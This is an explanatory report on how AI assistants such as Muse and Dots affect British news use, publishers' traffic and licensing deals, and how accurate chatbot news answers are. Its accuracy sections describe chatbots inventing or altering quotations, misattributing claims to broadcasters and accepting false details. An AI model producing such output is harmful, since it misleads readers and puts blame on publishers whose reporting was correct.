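About one in five British adults now get some of their news from AI, but few do so every week and hardly anyone relies on it. Publishers are losing visits from search, partly because of AI answers. Meta and OpenAI pay some publishers, mostly large ones, but most of those deals were made before Muse and Dots existed and may not cover these assistants.

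### How many people get news from AI

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found in its *News Report 2026* (2026) that 21% of people aged 16 and over use AI tools for news. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults and asked for the first time whether they had used AI to access news over the past month. Use was highest among 25 to 34-year-olds, at 37%. ChatGPT was the most popular tool, and 13% of all the adults had used it for news.

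The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, reported a much lower number. Its 2026 Digital News Report found that 4% of people in the UK and 6% in the US use AI chatbots for news each week. Neither figure had changed in a year, while the global figure rose from 7% to 10%. Nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories answered the online survey in January and February, according to *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026).

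The two British figures differ mainly because the surveys asked different questions. Ofcom asked about the past month, and the Reuters Institute about the past week. Since 2025, Ofcom has also encouraged people to include news they came across by chance, which raised reported news use on every platform. Ofcom's "AI tools" may be a broader category than the Reuters Institute's "AI chatbots", but this can't explain the whole gap, because Ofcom's figure for ChatGPT alone is three times the Reuters Institute's figure for all chatbots.

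The weekly figure is the better guide to habits such as reading a morning briefing. But neither survey measured Muse or Dots, because the Reuters Institute ran its survey months before they existed and Ofcom published its report before either reached the UK.

People who use chatbots for news tend to be keen news readers. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 18% of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots this way, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. This should worry publishers more than the overall numbers, because keen readers are also the most likely to pay for a subscription. In the UK, the most common use was summarising the news, which a briefing also does.

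Only 1% of people worldwide said AI was their main source of news. Ofcom found that 57% of British adults still go directly to publishers' websites and apps. Only 5% get their news solely through intermediaries, which include search engines, social media and AI. Ofcom concludes that intermediaries generally add to other sources rather than replace them. That may be true of which sources people use, but it could miss a fall in how often they use them, since a person who visits the *Guardian* website once a week instead of once a day still counts as a visitor.

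British adults spend an average of 72 minutes a day on news, Ponsford reports, including 26 on online intermediaries and only eight on publishers' own sites. Muse and Dots can take some of those eight minutes, but they can also take time from Facebook or Google, which would harm publishers less.

### The visits that AI answers replace

Publishers have long depended on referral traffic, which is visits through links on other services, and Google has supplied much of it. The Reuters Institute's *Trends and Predictions 2026* includes data from Chartbeat, which measures audiences for news sites. Visits from Google search fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States.

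AI may not have caused all of that fall. Chartbeat counts visits but doesn't record why people stopped coming, and Google often changes its rankings. The comparison also starts in the month of an American presidential election, when people look up far more news than usual.

In July 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, came closer to isolating the effect of AI by examining the browsing records of 900 US adults from March of that year. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of the visits with a summary. But Google doesn't show summaries at random. It may show them mostly for simple questions, for which people would have clicked fewer results anyway.

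Chatbots send some readers to news sites, but far fewer than the sites have lost from search. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, put ChatGPT's referrals to news sites at about 25 million between January and May 2025, up from about 1 million in the same months of 2024. It also estimated that monthly visits to news sites from search had fallen from more than 2.3 billion in mid-2024 to under 1.7 billion. By these estimates, ChatGPT's referrals in early 2025, roughly 5 million a month, amounted to less than 1% of the monthly search visits lost.

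Among people who use AI chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often click through to the original source, Tobitt reports. The Reuters Institute warns that people misremember such habits and tend to give the answer that sounds responsible. Pew's 1% is based on observed behaviour, but it is not directly comparable because it covers visits to Google rather than people who use a chatbot.

The Reuters Institute also asked why people click. The main reason was to get more detail, whether people came from chatbots, search or social media, but chatbot users gave it less often (51%, against 59% for search and 60% for social media). They were more likely to click to check the news or find out more about the source. A more reliable assistant would therefore give its users fewer reasons to visit publishers.

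All these measurements concern search engines and chatbots. No comparable figures for Muse or Dots appear to be public, but there are reasons to expect assistants to have a larger effect. When the Reuters Institute studied Google's AI summaries, Google had switched them off for searches directly about the latest news and showed links to original reporting instead. A personal AI assistant that sends a morning briefing summarises this kind of news. The briefing also arrives before the reader has searched for anything, so she doesn't see a page of search results alongside the summary.

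The effect could also be smaller. Publishers have few visits to lose from someone who used to get all her news from Facebook and rarely opened an article.

### How Meta and OpenAI make money from the assistants

Besides selling paid plans, Meta wants to earn money from Muse through its fee on purchases. Mark Zuckerberg confirmed this on 23 September at the Meta Connect conference.

A news briefing earns Meta no fee unless the reader later buys something. It may still be valuable, because someone who checks Muse for the headlines every morning is more likely to use it when they need a new washing machine. Newspapers once worked in much the same way. News attracted readers, and adverts for cars, jobs and houses paid for it. Unlike Meta, though, the newspapers that sold the adverts also employed the reporters.

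OpenAI relies on ChatGPT subscriptions. A subscriber pays the same whether her dot sends her a briefing every day or never, while each briefing uses some of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI therefore benefits from news only if it helps to attract subscribers or stops them from cancelling. That benefit could be large, but it would be hard to trace to any one article, so a publisher would find it hard to price.

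### Who got paid for the robot vacuum

Pete Pachal's test of Muse shows that the assistant can use a review site's research to sell a product without sending the reader to that site. According to Muse, it relied most on the review site Vacuum Wars, but its links led to shops or to a purchase inside the app.

The shops were Best Buy, Target and manufacturers' own stores, such as Dreame's. Amazon was missing because it had blocked Muse. Vacuum Wars earns its money from links to shops, nearly all to Amazon, so even if Muse had tried to credit the reviewer by using its links, most would have led to a shop where Muse couldn't complete a purchase.

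Pachal also checked whether Meta was profiting and found no clear sign that it was. Several of the links carried no tracking code for the Muse app, though one had the manufacturer's own Facebook advertising tag. Meta may collect its fee only on purchases inside the app, which Pachal couldn't observe, or it may not have started charging yet.

One test can't show how often this happens or prove that Vacuum Wars lost a sale. Someone who had never heard of the site might otherwise have read Wirecutter, in which case Wirecutter lost the commission instead. But a single lost reader can be expensive for a review site. Assuming a $500 vacuum and a 3% commission, one sale earns the site $15. An ordinary news article would need hundreds of visits to earn that from adverts.

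### Which publishers have deals

Meta and OpenAI both pay some publishers. Meta announced a group of deals in December 2025, and *Meta signs raft of AI content licensing deals* (Ponsford, 2025) lists them all. Meta had added four more publishers by March 2026, according to the website The Keyword. *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (OpenAI, 2024) describes one of OpenAI's biggest agreements. OpenAI's most recent agreement is with Future, the British publisher of TechRadar. Future renewed its deal on 3 December 2026, the day after Dots reached the UK, and said its articles would continue to appear in ChatGPT (Future, 2026).

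| AI company | Publishers | Date | What the announced terms cover | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | USA Today and its network of regional papers, People Inc, CNN, Le Monde Group, Fox News and Fox Sports, The Washington Examiner, The Daily Caller | December 2025 | Real-time content in Meta AI, with links to the publishers | Ponsford |
| Meta | News Corp, Le Figaro, Prisa, Süddeutsche Zeitung | By March 2026 | Answers to news questions in Meta AI, on Meta's apps and devices | The Keyword |
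| OpenAI | News Corp, including *The Times*, *The Sun* and *The Wall Street Journal* | May 2024 | Answers to users' questions, and improving OpenAI's products | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Future | Renewed December 2026 | Specialist news and lifestyle articles in ChatGPT | Future |

The table is incomplete. The Keyword also lists Reuters among Meta's partners. Since 2023, OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian*, Condé Nast and *The Washington Post*, among others. It also reached a commercial deal with the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* that ended a lawsuit, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026).

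AI companies do pay the largest publishers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. The newspaper put Meta's deal with News Corp at up to $50 million a year. Together, the two deals could be worth about $100 million a year to News Corp.

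Most publishers have no such deal, and it may be too late to get one. Pachal reports that a publishing executive told a meeting in London that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who built a database of how newsrooms use AI, thinks the market for deals with AI model makers is effectively closed.

Training is becoming a less common part of the deals that do get signed, according to Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 of them by September 2026 (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). That could help publishers in the long run. An AI company can train a model on an old archive and never need to pay for it again, but an assistant needs current news each time it writes a briefing.

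A deal may also make a publisher more visible. In June 2026, ChatGPT cited news pages from publishers with OpenAI deals an average of 10.2 times each, compared with 6.9 times for pages from other publishers (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*). The figures come from Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, which analysed 129.3 million citations on seven AI platforms.

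OpenAI may have favored its partners, but it also chose to sign well-known publishers, which ChatGPT might have cited often anyway. Publishers that signed with Google and Perplexity had no similar advantage on those companies' platforms, which makes fame alone a less convincing explanation, though the companies didn't all sign the same publishers. If OpenAI does favor its partners and this extends to Dots, a local paper without a deal would get no fee, and rivals with deals would get more of the mentions.

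### Do the deals cover Muse and Dots?

None of the announcements lists Muse or Dots among the products covered, and most were published before either assistant existed. The contracts are private, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' descriptions, which can be read in more than one way.

Meta's deals concern Meta AI. Muse is a separate product, which suggests that the deals don't cover it. But The Keyword describes them as applying on WhatsApp, among other places, and people can also message Muse there, which leaves some doubt. If a WhatsApp user asks both assistants the same question about a train strike, the publisher may have licensed only Meta AI's answer.

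OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is worded more broadly, letting OpenAI display articles "in response to user questions" and also use them "to enhance its products". A text that a dot sends unprompted is hard to describe as a response to a question, but Dots is an OpenAI product. Future's renewal covers ChatGPT, and Dots is part of ChatGPT, so OpenAI has a reasonable case that the renewal covers dots too. Future could have raised the matter when it signed, but whether it did is not public.

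A dot might read *The Times* through OpenAI's licensed supply, an ordinary visit to the website or its user's subscription. The News Corp deal could cover the licensed supply but not reading through a subscription. If an assistant doesn't need permission to read a public page, which is partly a question of copyright law, the company that makes it has less reason to extend the deals.

### Flat fees, meters and shared revenue

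News Corp's deals are usually described as flat fees, in which an AI company pays an agreed sum for access over a period. Both sides know the cost in advance and don't have to measure use. The publisher takes the risk that its work will be used far more than it expected. If it agreed a price in 2024 for answers in a chatbot, its articles could later appear in millions of daily briefings for no extra money.

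Under **payment per crawl**, an AI company pays each time its program collects a page. TollBit offers this at more than 7,000 publishers' sites, according to Pachal. The publisher sets the price, and a program has to pay it or leave. The publisher gets paid whether or not the page is useful, so this method suits a personal AI assistant that checks the same site every day and usually has nothing to report.

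Under **payment per use**, an AI company pays only when an article contributes to an answer. Cloudflare moved from charging per crawl to this model in July 2026, starting with two AI search companies, You.com and Ceramic.ai. Microsoft and Google are testing similar schemes. AI companies have good reason to prefer this model, since AirOps found in a study of more than 548,000 pages that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves gets into its final answers.

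The other 85% still has some value. If an assistant reads five reports of a pay offer and cites the clearest, the other four may have helped it check the amount. Their publishers would earn nothing if the scheme counted only citations.

**Revenue sharing** gives publishers a percentage of what customers pay. In August 2025, Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription with 80% of the money going to publishers. Perplexity promised to count an AI agent's actions on a publisher's site as well as human visits and citations, which made the plan unusually well suited to assistants. But publishers' income depends on how many people subscribe, and they have to trust the AI company's figures.

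Factiva shows that a paid model can work. Dow Jones, a News Corp company, sells this database of news and business information to banks, law firms and other organisations, and Factiva pays royalties to the publishers whose articles it carries. In 2024 it introduced AI summaries that draw on publications whose owners had agreed to this use, and thousands of publications have signed up. A small publisher can therefore earn something from AI without negotiating with an AI company itself.

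Factiva has an advantage over Muse in that its customers already pay for information, often because a mistake could cost them a great deal. Their lawyers also want to know that they have permission to use it. Muse's users get summaries free, alongside help with everyday tasks such as shopping lists. Dots is closer to Factiva in one respect, because every user pays for a subscription and OpenAI could share that revenue with publishers.

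All these schemes compete with companies that sell other people's pages cheaply. Exa, a data broker that collects web pages and supplies them to AI developers, charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. Jonathan Roberts of People Inc told Pachal that such businesses "do not create things, they resell things". An AI company that can buy the same text from a broker has less reason to pay the publisher's price. People Inc now blocks all but 38 of the tens of thousands of different bots that try to copy its sites each day. The *Financial Times* reported that a single trial account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 network addresses.

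Publishers are trying to improve their position by agreeing on what to ask for. In October, Tobitt (2026) reported in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that *The New York Times* was among many new members of SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licensing. Such standards could settle in advance whether "use" includes an assistant's background checks or unprompted texts, but they wouldn't oblige Meta or OpenAI to sign a licensing deal.

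### How much would a briefing have to pay?

A publisher breaks even if an assistant pays it as much as it loses in visits. Suppose a briefing uses *n* stories, all from one publisher, and displaces *d* visits that are worth *r* each. The publisher loses *d* × *r*, so the price it needs for each story is:

price per story = (*d* × *r*) ÷ *n*

The following numbers are assumptions, chosen to keep the sums simple. The nurse's briefing contains six stories from her favourite newspaper. Without the briefing, she would have visited the newspaper's website twice that morning, and each visit would have earned 3 cents from adverts. The newspaper loses 6 cents, so it needs 1 cent per story to break even.

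The answer depends heavily on what she would have done without the briefing. If she visited the site only one morning in four, the briefing displaces half a visit on average rather than two. If she never visited, the newspaper loses nothing, however many of its stories the assistant uses. Links can also reduce the loss or turn it into a gain.

| What the reader would have done, and does now | Net visits lost per briefing | Break-even price per story |
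|---|---|---|
| Visited twice every morning; now never visits | 2 | 1 cent |
| Visited twice every morning; now opens one link from the briefing | 1 | 0.5 cents |
| Visited twice, one morning in four; now never visits | 0.5 | 0.25 cents |
| Never visited; still doesn't | 0 | Nothing |
| Never visited; now opens one link in every ten briefings | −0.1 | Nothing; the publisher gains 0.3 cents per briefing |

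Subscriptions change the result much more than clicks do. If the nurse cancels a $10-a-month subscription because 30 briefings a month give her enough news, the newspaper loses about 33 cents per briefing. To make up for that, it would need 5 to 6 cents per story, more than five times the price in the first row. So the keen readers in the Reuters Institute's survey matter to publishers out of proportion to their number.

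At 1 cent per story, the price is ten times what Exa charges for a page, and Exa keeps its fee. The price is still small for an AI company. Six stories a day for 30 days would cost $1.80 per reader, or 9% of a $20 ChatGPT Plus subscription. Meta would have to earn the money from shopping. If its fee were 2%, which is again an assumption, a reader would need to spend $90 a month through Muse to cover the cost of her news.

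By the same figures, a large flat fee looks generous for now. A payment of $50 million a year would offset the losses from about 2.3 million such briefings a day, and Muse had 5.2 million daily users at the end of November. Only some of them ask for news, and few would get all of it from one publisher. But the fee that Meta reportedly pays News Corp also covers Meta AI's other uses of News Corp's articles, and it would look less generous if Muse had 100 million users.

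Real briefings draw on several publishers, which makes a fair price harder to set. Suppose the six stories come from six newspapers, but the nurse used to visit only one of them. At 1 cent per story, the total paid matches the 6 cents lost, but the newspaper that lost the visits receives only 1 cent, and the other five are paid though they lost none. A fee based on each publisher's losses would fix this, but a newspaper the nurse had never visited would receive nothing, even if it broke an important story.

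That newspaper could reasonably object that breaking even is the wrong standard. It paid for the reporting, the assistant's user benefited from it, and most businesses charge new customers as well as old ones. The formula gives the lowest price that leaves a publisher no worse off than before, but the story could be worth much more to the reader.

Publishers also can't measure *d* on their own. A newspaper can see that visits have fallen, but not which former visitors now get a briefing, or whether they had lost interest in the news anyway. Meta or OpenAI could measure *d* by offering briefings to a randomly chosen half of willing users for a month and comparing how often each half visited news sites. They would need the users' consent and some help from publishers to count the visits.

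## How accurate is the news that AI assistants give?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the news briefings that Muse or Dots produce. The nearest evidence is on chatbots, and in 2025 almost half of their answers to news questions had a serious fault. By early 2026, the best chatbots got most individual facts right when they found the right article. Their choice of sources is still a weakness, and briefings add another risk because the assistant also chooses which subjects to cover.

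### How a briefing differs from a chatbot's answer

Readers of a morning briefing can't easily tell what the assistant left out, because they haven't asked about anything in particular. Someone who asks a chatbot how many people died in an earthquake may notice if the reply doesn't answer the question.

An assistant also has several chances to make a mistake in each briefing. If each of six items independently had a 5% chance of containing an error, about one briefing in four would contain at least one error.

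On the other hand, an assistant that works in the background can take longer and open more pages than a free chatbot that replies in seconds. Dots also runs on newer models than the chatbots in the most detailed studies. A briefing's error rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rates below.

### What the EBU and BBC found in 2025

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which uses "AI assistants" to mean chatbots. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

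Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least one problem, including minor ones, in 81%.

| Problem | What the journalists looked for | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Claims that the cited source doesn't support, or no direct source at all | 31% |
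| Accuracy | Wrong facts or wrong quotations | 20% |
| Context | Missing information that a non-expert needs | 14% |
| Quotations | Invented, altered or misattributed words | 12% of answers with quotations |
| Opinion | Opinions presented as facts | 6% |
| Editorialising | Judgements that the chatbot added and seemed to attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that referred to the broadcaster's work |

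Some of the mistakes were basic. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's bin collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity altered one quotation from a union leader and apparently invented two others.

The chatbots did worst on stories that changed quickly or depended on disputed claims. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noticed that chatbots often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. This is a bad sign for briefings, which consist largely of developing stories.

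Gemini pushed up the overall figure, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots. It often credited a broadcaster for a claim and then gave no link, or a link to someone else's website. The study's prompts may have encouraged this, because they all asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The four chatbots had significant accuracy problems at almost the same rate, in 18% to 22% of answers.

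The test was also easier because broadcasters that normally block AI systems lifted their blocks. Broadcasters also had to choose the questions well in advance, which ruled out most breaking news.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the chatbots' names helped prevent bias towards one company, but people could still have marked all the chatbots too strictly. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, probably partly because some people marked more strictly than others.

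### Do newer models do better?

The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study. In July 2026 it was still quoting the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Of the BBC's share of the answers, 37% had a significant problem of some kind, down from 51% in a smaller test it ran six months earlier, in December 2024. Significant problems with accuracy fell from 31% to 25%. The improvement may have been larger than these figures suggest, because the earlier test used paid versions of three of the chatbots and the later one used only free versions. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both tests, and its accuracy did not improve.

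The best evidence on newer models comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). For 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected new BBC articles in six languages and had an AI model write multiple-choice questions about details such as a place, a date or a number. Six chatbots with web search each answered 2,100 questions, typically within a day of the article's publication.

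Gemini 3 Flash was 95.6% accurate and Grok 4 was 95.0% accurate. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also scored above 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and its older and smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%.

Multiple-choice questions make the chatbots look more accurate than they are. Even without web search, the chatbots picked the right answer 51% to 61% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 20%. In a one-day check in April, the best systems scored 11% to 13% lower when they had to answer in their own words. A drop of that size would put even the top score in the low or mid-80s.

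Newer models therefore probably get more facts right, but the two studies measured different things. If a chatbot named the right city but cited an article that never mentions the city, Suzgun and colleagues would mark the answer correct, while the EBU's journalists would record a sourcing failure.

More than 70% of the errors in the newer study happened because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant source. When it had the right article, it almost always extracted the right answer. The BBC was an easy case because search engines index its articles well. A newspaper that blocks an assistant protects its work, but the assistant may then use a worse source and give its user a less accurate briefing.

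Accuracy was also lower for questions in Hindi, at 79%, than for the other languages, which ranged from 89% to 91%. The chatbots wrote good Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages reported different details.

The chatbots were also easy to mislead. When the researchers added a small false detail to a question, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model. The weakest model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A scheduled briefing gives the user fewer chances to introduce such a mistake, but the assistant's own notes could contain one. If the notes have the wrong date for a strike, the assistant may search for news of a strike on that day and write as if there were one.

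None of this applies directly to Muse, because neither study included Meta's models.

### Tests on elections and propaganda

Tests about elections have produced worse results. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. This figure includes answers whose facts were all correct. Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of the experts who work with Forum AI, explains that a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet also counted against an answer.

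Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error. This rate is higher than those in Suzgun's study partly because a full answer makes many claims, any of which could be wrong, while a multiple-choice question tests only one.

On 2 November, the day before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, which raised concerns that such answers could influence their votes.

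Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that chatbots were more likely than search engines to challenge false claims from foreign propaganda. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions, each containing such a claim, to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

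Google objected to the method. It told NPR that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such queries are rare (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

This result is compatible with Suzgun's finding that false details easily mislead chatbots. A search can usually find a published rebuttal of well-known propaganda, but not of a small error that a user has just made. NPR's test also shows that search engines, which many people would otherwise use, make mistakes too.

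### Council websites instead of local reporters

For local news, chatbots often cite the council or the police instead of the newspaper. The research that Waugh reported in October 2026 came from Searchable, a company that specialises in making brands visible in AI answers. Searchable asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews search features 20 questions about each of 100 UK towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions and sport. It used 30,000 prompts in total, so it must have asked each tool each question about three times. The answers contained 244,725 citations.

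ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. For questions about crime, police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers and accounted for 57.8% of the material, probably measured in citations. Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local title among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources.

Searchable reports that local newspapers received 21.2% of ChatGPT's citations and national newspapers 18.8%, which seems to contradict the 0.9%. The two local figures must be percentages of different totals. The larger one may be a share of citations to news sites only, but Waugh's article doesn't explain. Searchable also benefits if publishers worry about their visibility. The general pattern is still believable, because a council website is free to read and covers its own decisions in detail.

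An official source is often the best one. A council knows which roads it has closed, and a newspaper would only repeat the list. But the council is a much poorer source on a disputed decision.

Suppose Leeds City Council votes to close a day centre. Its statement will probably give the closure date and the reasons. A reporter who went to the meeting could add that several councillors from the ruling party voted against the closure, and that the council had promised families in the spring that the centre was safe. The council has no duty to include either fact in its statement. Police forces likewise choose which incidents to publicise, and a force isn't an independent source on a complaint about its own officers.

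A briefing that used only the council's statement could pass every fact-check, but it would bring no readers to the newspaper's website. If the paper eventually stopped sending a reporter, the assistant would have only the statement to summarise.

### Whose journalism the assistant uses

Chatbots also use some national publishers more than others. In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, studied which news outlets four AI tools used. Its press release, *Revealed* (2026), says ChatGPT drew most on *The Guardian*, Reuters and *The Independent*, and drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. The think tank blames unclear rules, under which AI companies pay some outlets and prioritise them, use others for free and leave out those that block them. *The Guardian* has a deal with OpenAI, and the BBC blocks AI crawlers.

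A British reader who relied on ChatGPT would therefore see little from the BBC, for reasons unconnected with the quality of its reporting.

Some of AI systems' preferences among sources may help readers. *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR* (Pachal, 2026) cites research by 5W, a public relations firm, which found that AI systems tend to prefer specialist publications to general news on the subjects those publications cover. A nurse who wants to know about NHS pay might be better served by a nursing magazine than by a national newspaper. Pachal also mentions separate studies in which journalism made up 20% to 30% of the links that AI search engines cited.

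Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots use noticeably different sources for the same events. People who choose Muse or Dots could therefore also be choosing a set of newspapers, without seeing which ones.

### What personal details might change

An assistant's notes about its user could widen these differences. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III of MIT are studying what chatbots tell voters. Answers can vary by user, according to the headline of a *New York Times* report on their work, but the researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

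In the EBU and BBC study, Canada's public broadcaster asked ChatGPT in French whether Trump was starting a trade war, and ChatGPT answered that he was, mainly against Canada and Mexico. A Belgian broadcaster asked Perplexity the same question in Dutch, and Perplexity answered that the main target was the European Union. The chatbots and the languages both differed, so this was not a clean test of personalisation. But a dot with access to its owner's location could easily produce the same effect, and each owner would think that the trade war was aimed mainly at their own country or region.

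Only the nurse sees her briefing, so nobody else can point out what it leaves out. Newspapers also select stories, and some readers choose a paper for its selection, but everyone who buys the paper sees the same front page, so a rival or an annoyed reader can point out what is missing.

### True sentences that mislead

One ChatGPT answer in the EBU and BBC study shows how a summary can mislead even when its numbers are correct. A Belgian broadcaster asked whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. A reader would conclude that climate change made about 11% of them worse.

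The source ChatGPT cited gives a very different impression. Researchers had recorded 219 weather disasters but had enough information to study only 29 in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

ChatGPT's sentence contains one factual error, the word "analysed". Suppose a briefing corrected it and wrote: "Researchers recorded 219 weather disasters in 2024. They found that climate change had intensified 25." Both sentences are true, but a reader would still conclude that climate change intensified only 11% of the disasters, because the briefing doesn't mention that nobody investigated 190 of them in detail.

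Short summaries are probably more prone to problems with context. Copilot had significant problems of this kind in 23% of its answers, about twice the rate of the other chatbots. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot's answers being the shortest of the four. A briefing that gives each story two or three sentences has the same problem.

### Who gets the blame

Readers blame both the AI company and the cited publisher for errors. In BBC research that accompanied the EBU study, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that people of all ages held the cited source at least partly responsible.

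AI assistants can attribute errors to publishers whose reporting was correct. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's work, 15% misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy. In one case, ChatGPT cited the BBC for a claim that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a wrongly convicted man was cleared. The BBC had reported that the police began the new investigation while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who checked the answer called it unfair to the police and said it would lead to an editorial complaint.

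The BBC can correct such a mistake in its own article, but not in a message that an assistant has already sent, and it probably won't know that the message exists.

Many people don't expect errors. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. A publisher's name may add to that confidence. In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, Reeves (2026) uses a survey to argue that publishers play a crucial part in making AI answers plausible.

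Publishers that ask assistants to name them are therefore taking a risk. Being named gives them credit for their reporting, but it also makes a faulty summary more believable and leaves them with part of the blame. A link to the article reduces the risk by letting readers check, though few will check thoroughly. Some journalists in the EBU study needed several hours to work through a single answer.

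## What do the law and regulators require?

Before Muse launched in Britain on 24 November 2026, Meta changed its terms after talks with the CMA, the competition and consumer regulator, and made a promise to the ICO, the data protection regulator. Neither the change nor the promise concerns publishers. A new CMA rule gives publishers more control over their work but applies only to Google. For Muse and Dots, publishers have to rely on general competition law and on copyright law that Parliament wrote before such assistants existed.

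### What Meta agreed before the UK launch

Meta told the CMA several weeks in advance that it planned to launch Muse in Britain. On launch day the CMA (2026) announced that Meta had since changed its terms and conditions "to make them fairer for consumers". The CMA did not describe the changes, as Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) points out. Anyone can compare Muse's British and American terms, but some of the differences may be unrelated to the CMA.

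The CMA expects any company that offers a personal AI assistant to ensure that it works as advertised and that users can easily control what it can access and do. It also expects the terms to contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. That last point matters in disputes like Matt Robb's, where he and Meta disagreed about what he had allowed Muse to do with his address.

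Meta has promised the ICO a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the scheme will let the regulator scrutinise the technology, people's experience of it and their feedback. The ICO did not say how often Meta will report or whether anyone else will see the results. Data protection law binds Meta whether or not it keeps to the scheme. The ICO also told Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public should include people who email a Muse user but don't use Muse themselves.

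Consumer law might help a reader if Meta advertised Muse's news briefings as more reliable than they are. It would do little for the newspaper whose reporting the briefing uses, because the newspaper isn't Meta's customer here. The regulators came closest to discussing news in a joint statement of 30 October, quoted by Ingham, which includes misleading information among the risks of AI agents.

The CMA and ICO issued that statement with Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect from companies that launch personal AI agents (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The quoted passage doesn't name the companies at fault. The CMA wrote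 that it expected products similar to Muse to arrive in the coming months, and Dots arrived eight days later.

### The CMA's rule for Google

The CMA has done more for publishers by regulating Google. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal label for a company with substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. This status lets the CMA write rules, called conduct requirements, for that company alone. The CMA imposed the first requirement on 3 June 2026. It covers anyone who puts content on the web, from *The Guardian* to a hobbyist blogger.

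Before the rule, publishers worried that they had too little choice over how Google's AI used the pages Google collected for search. They can now withhold those pages from training, including fine-tuning (the later adjustment of a model), and from grounding, in which an AI system uses a page to write or check a particular answer. Grounding is more relevant to a morning briefing, because a model can't have learned today's news in training.

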